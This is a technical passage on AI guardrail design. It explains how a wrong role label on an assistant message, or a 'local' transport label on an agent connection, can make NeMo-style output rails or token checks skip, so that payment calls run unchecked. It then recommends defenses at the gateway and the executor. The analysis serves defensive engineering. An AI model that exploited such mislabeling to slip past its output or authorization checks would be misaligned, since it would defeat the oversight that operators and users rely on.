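The company's own software can still skip a check because of a wrong label. NeMo's message check ignores the roles `system`, `context` and `tool` when it picks rails. If a bug labels an assistant's message as `tool` without changing its text, and the list contains no other messages, no output rail runs and the status is PASSED. Explicitly requesting output rails doesn't help on IORails, which finds no assistant text and skips them.

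Transport labels can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer connects an agent to a local program that forwards every call to a payment server on the web. The agent's software classifies the connection as local, so it treats the web token check as not applicable. If the payment server relies on the agent's side to check the token instead of checking it itself, the token is never checked.

The gateway should therefore decide from the message it has parsed and use the label only as a hint. If the label is "text only" but the message contains a tool call, the gateway should run the check or refuse the call. The Model Context Protocol has a comparable rule for its HTTP headers, which repeat some fields from the message body. It treats the body as the source of truth and requires each transport that copies fields this way to define how it rejects a mismatch.

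Some labels have to come from configuration, because a text-only rail can't detect what travels on other channels. An administrator can record that the rail receives no tool calls. That record should turn off only the rail's tool-call check, not the executor's, so that a mistaken record can't release a payment.

The executor is the last safeguard, since it has the call. If a call arrives with a report that authorization was not applicable, the two conflict, and the executor should refuse the call and raise an alarm. It should also keep its own count of the calls it runs. In the example with 1,000 turns, the check passed 95 calls, so if the executor's log shows 97, at least two ran without approval.
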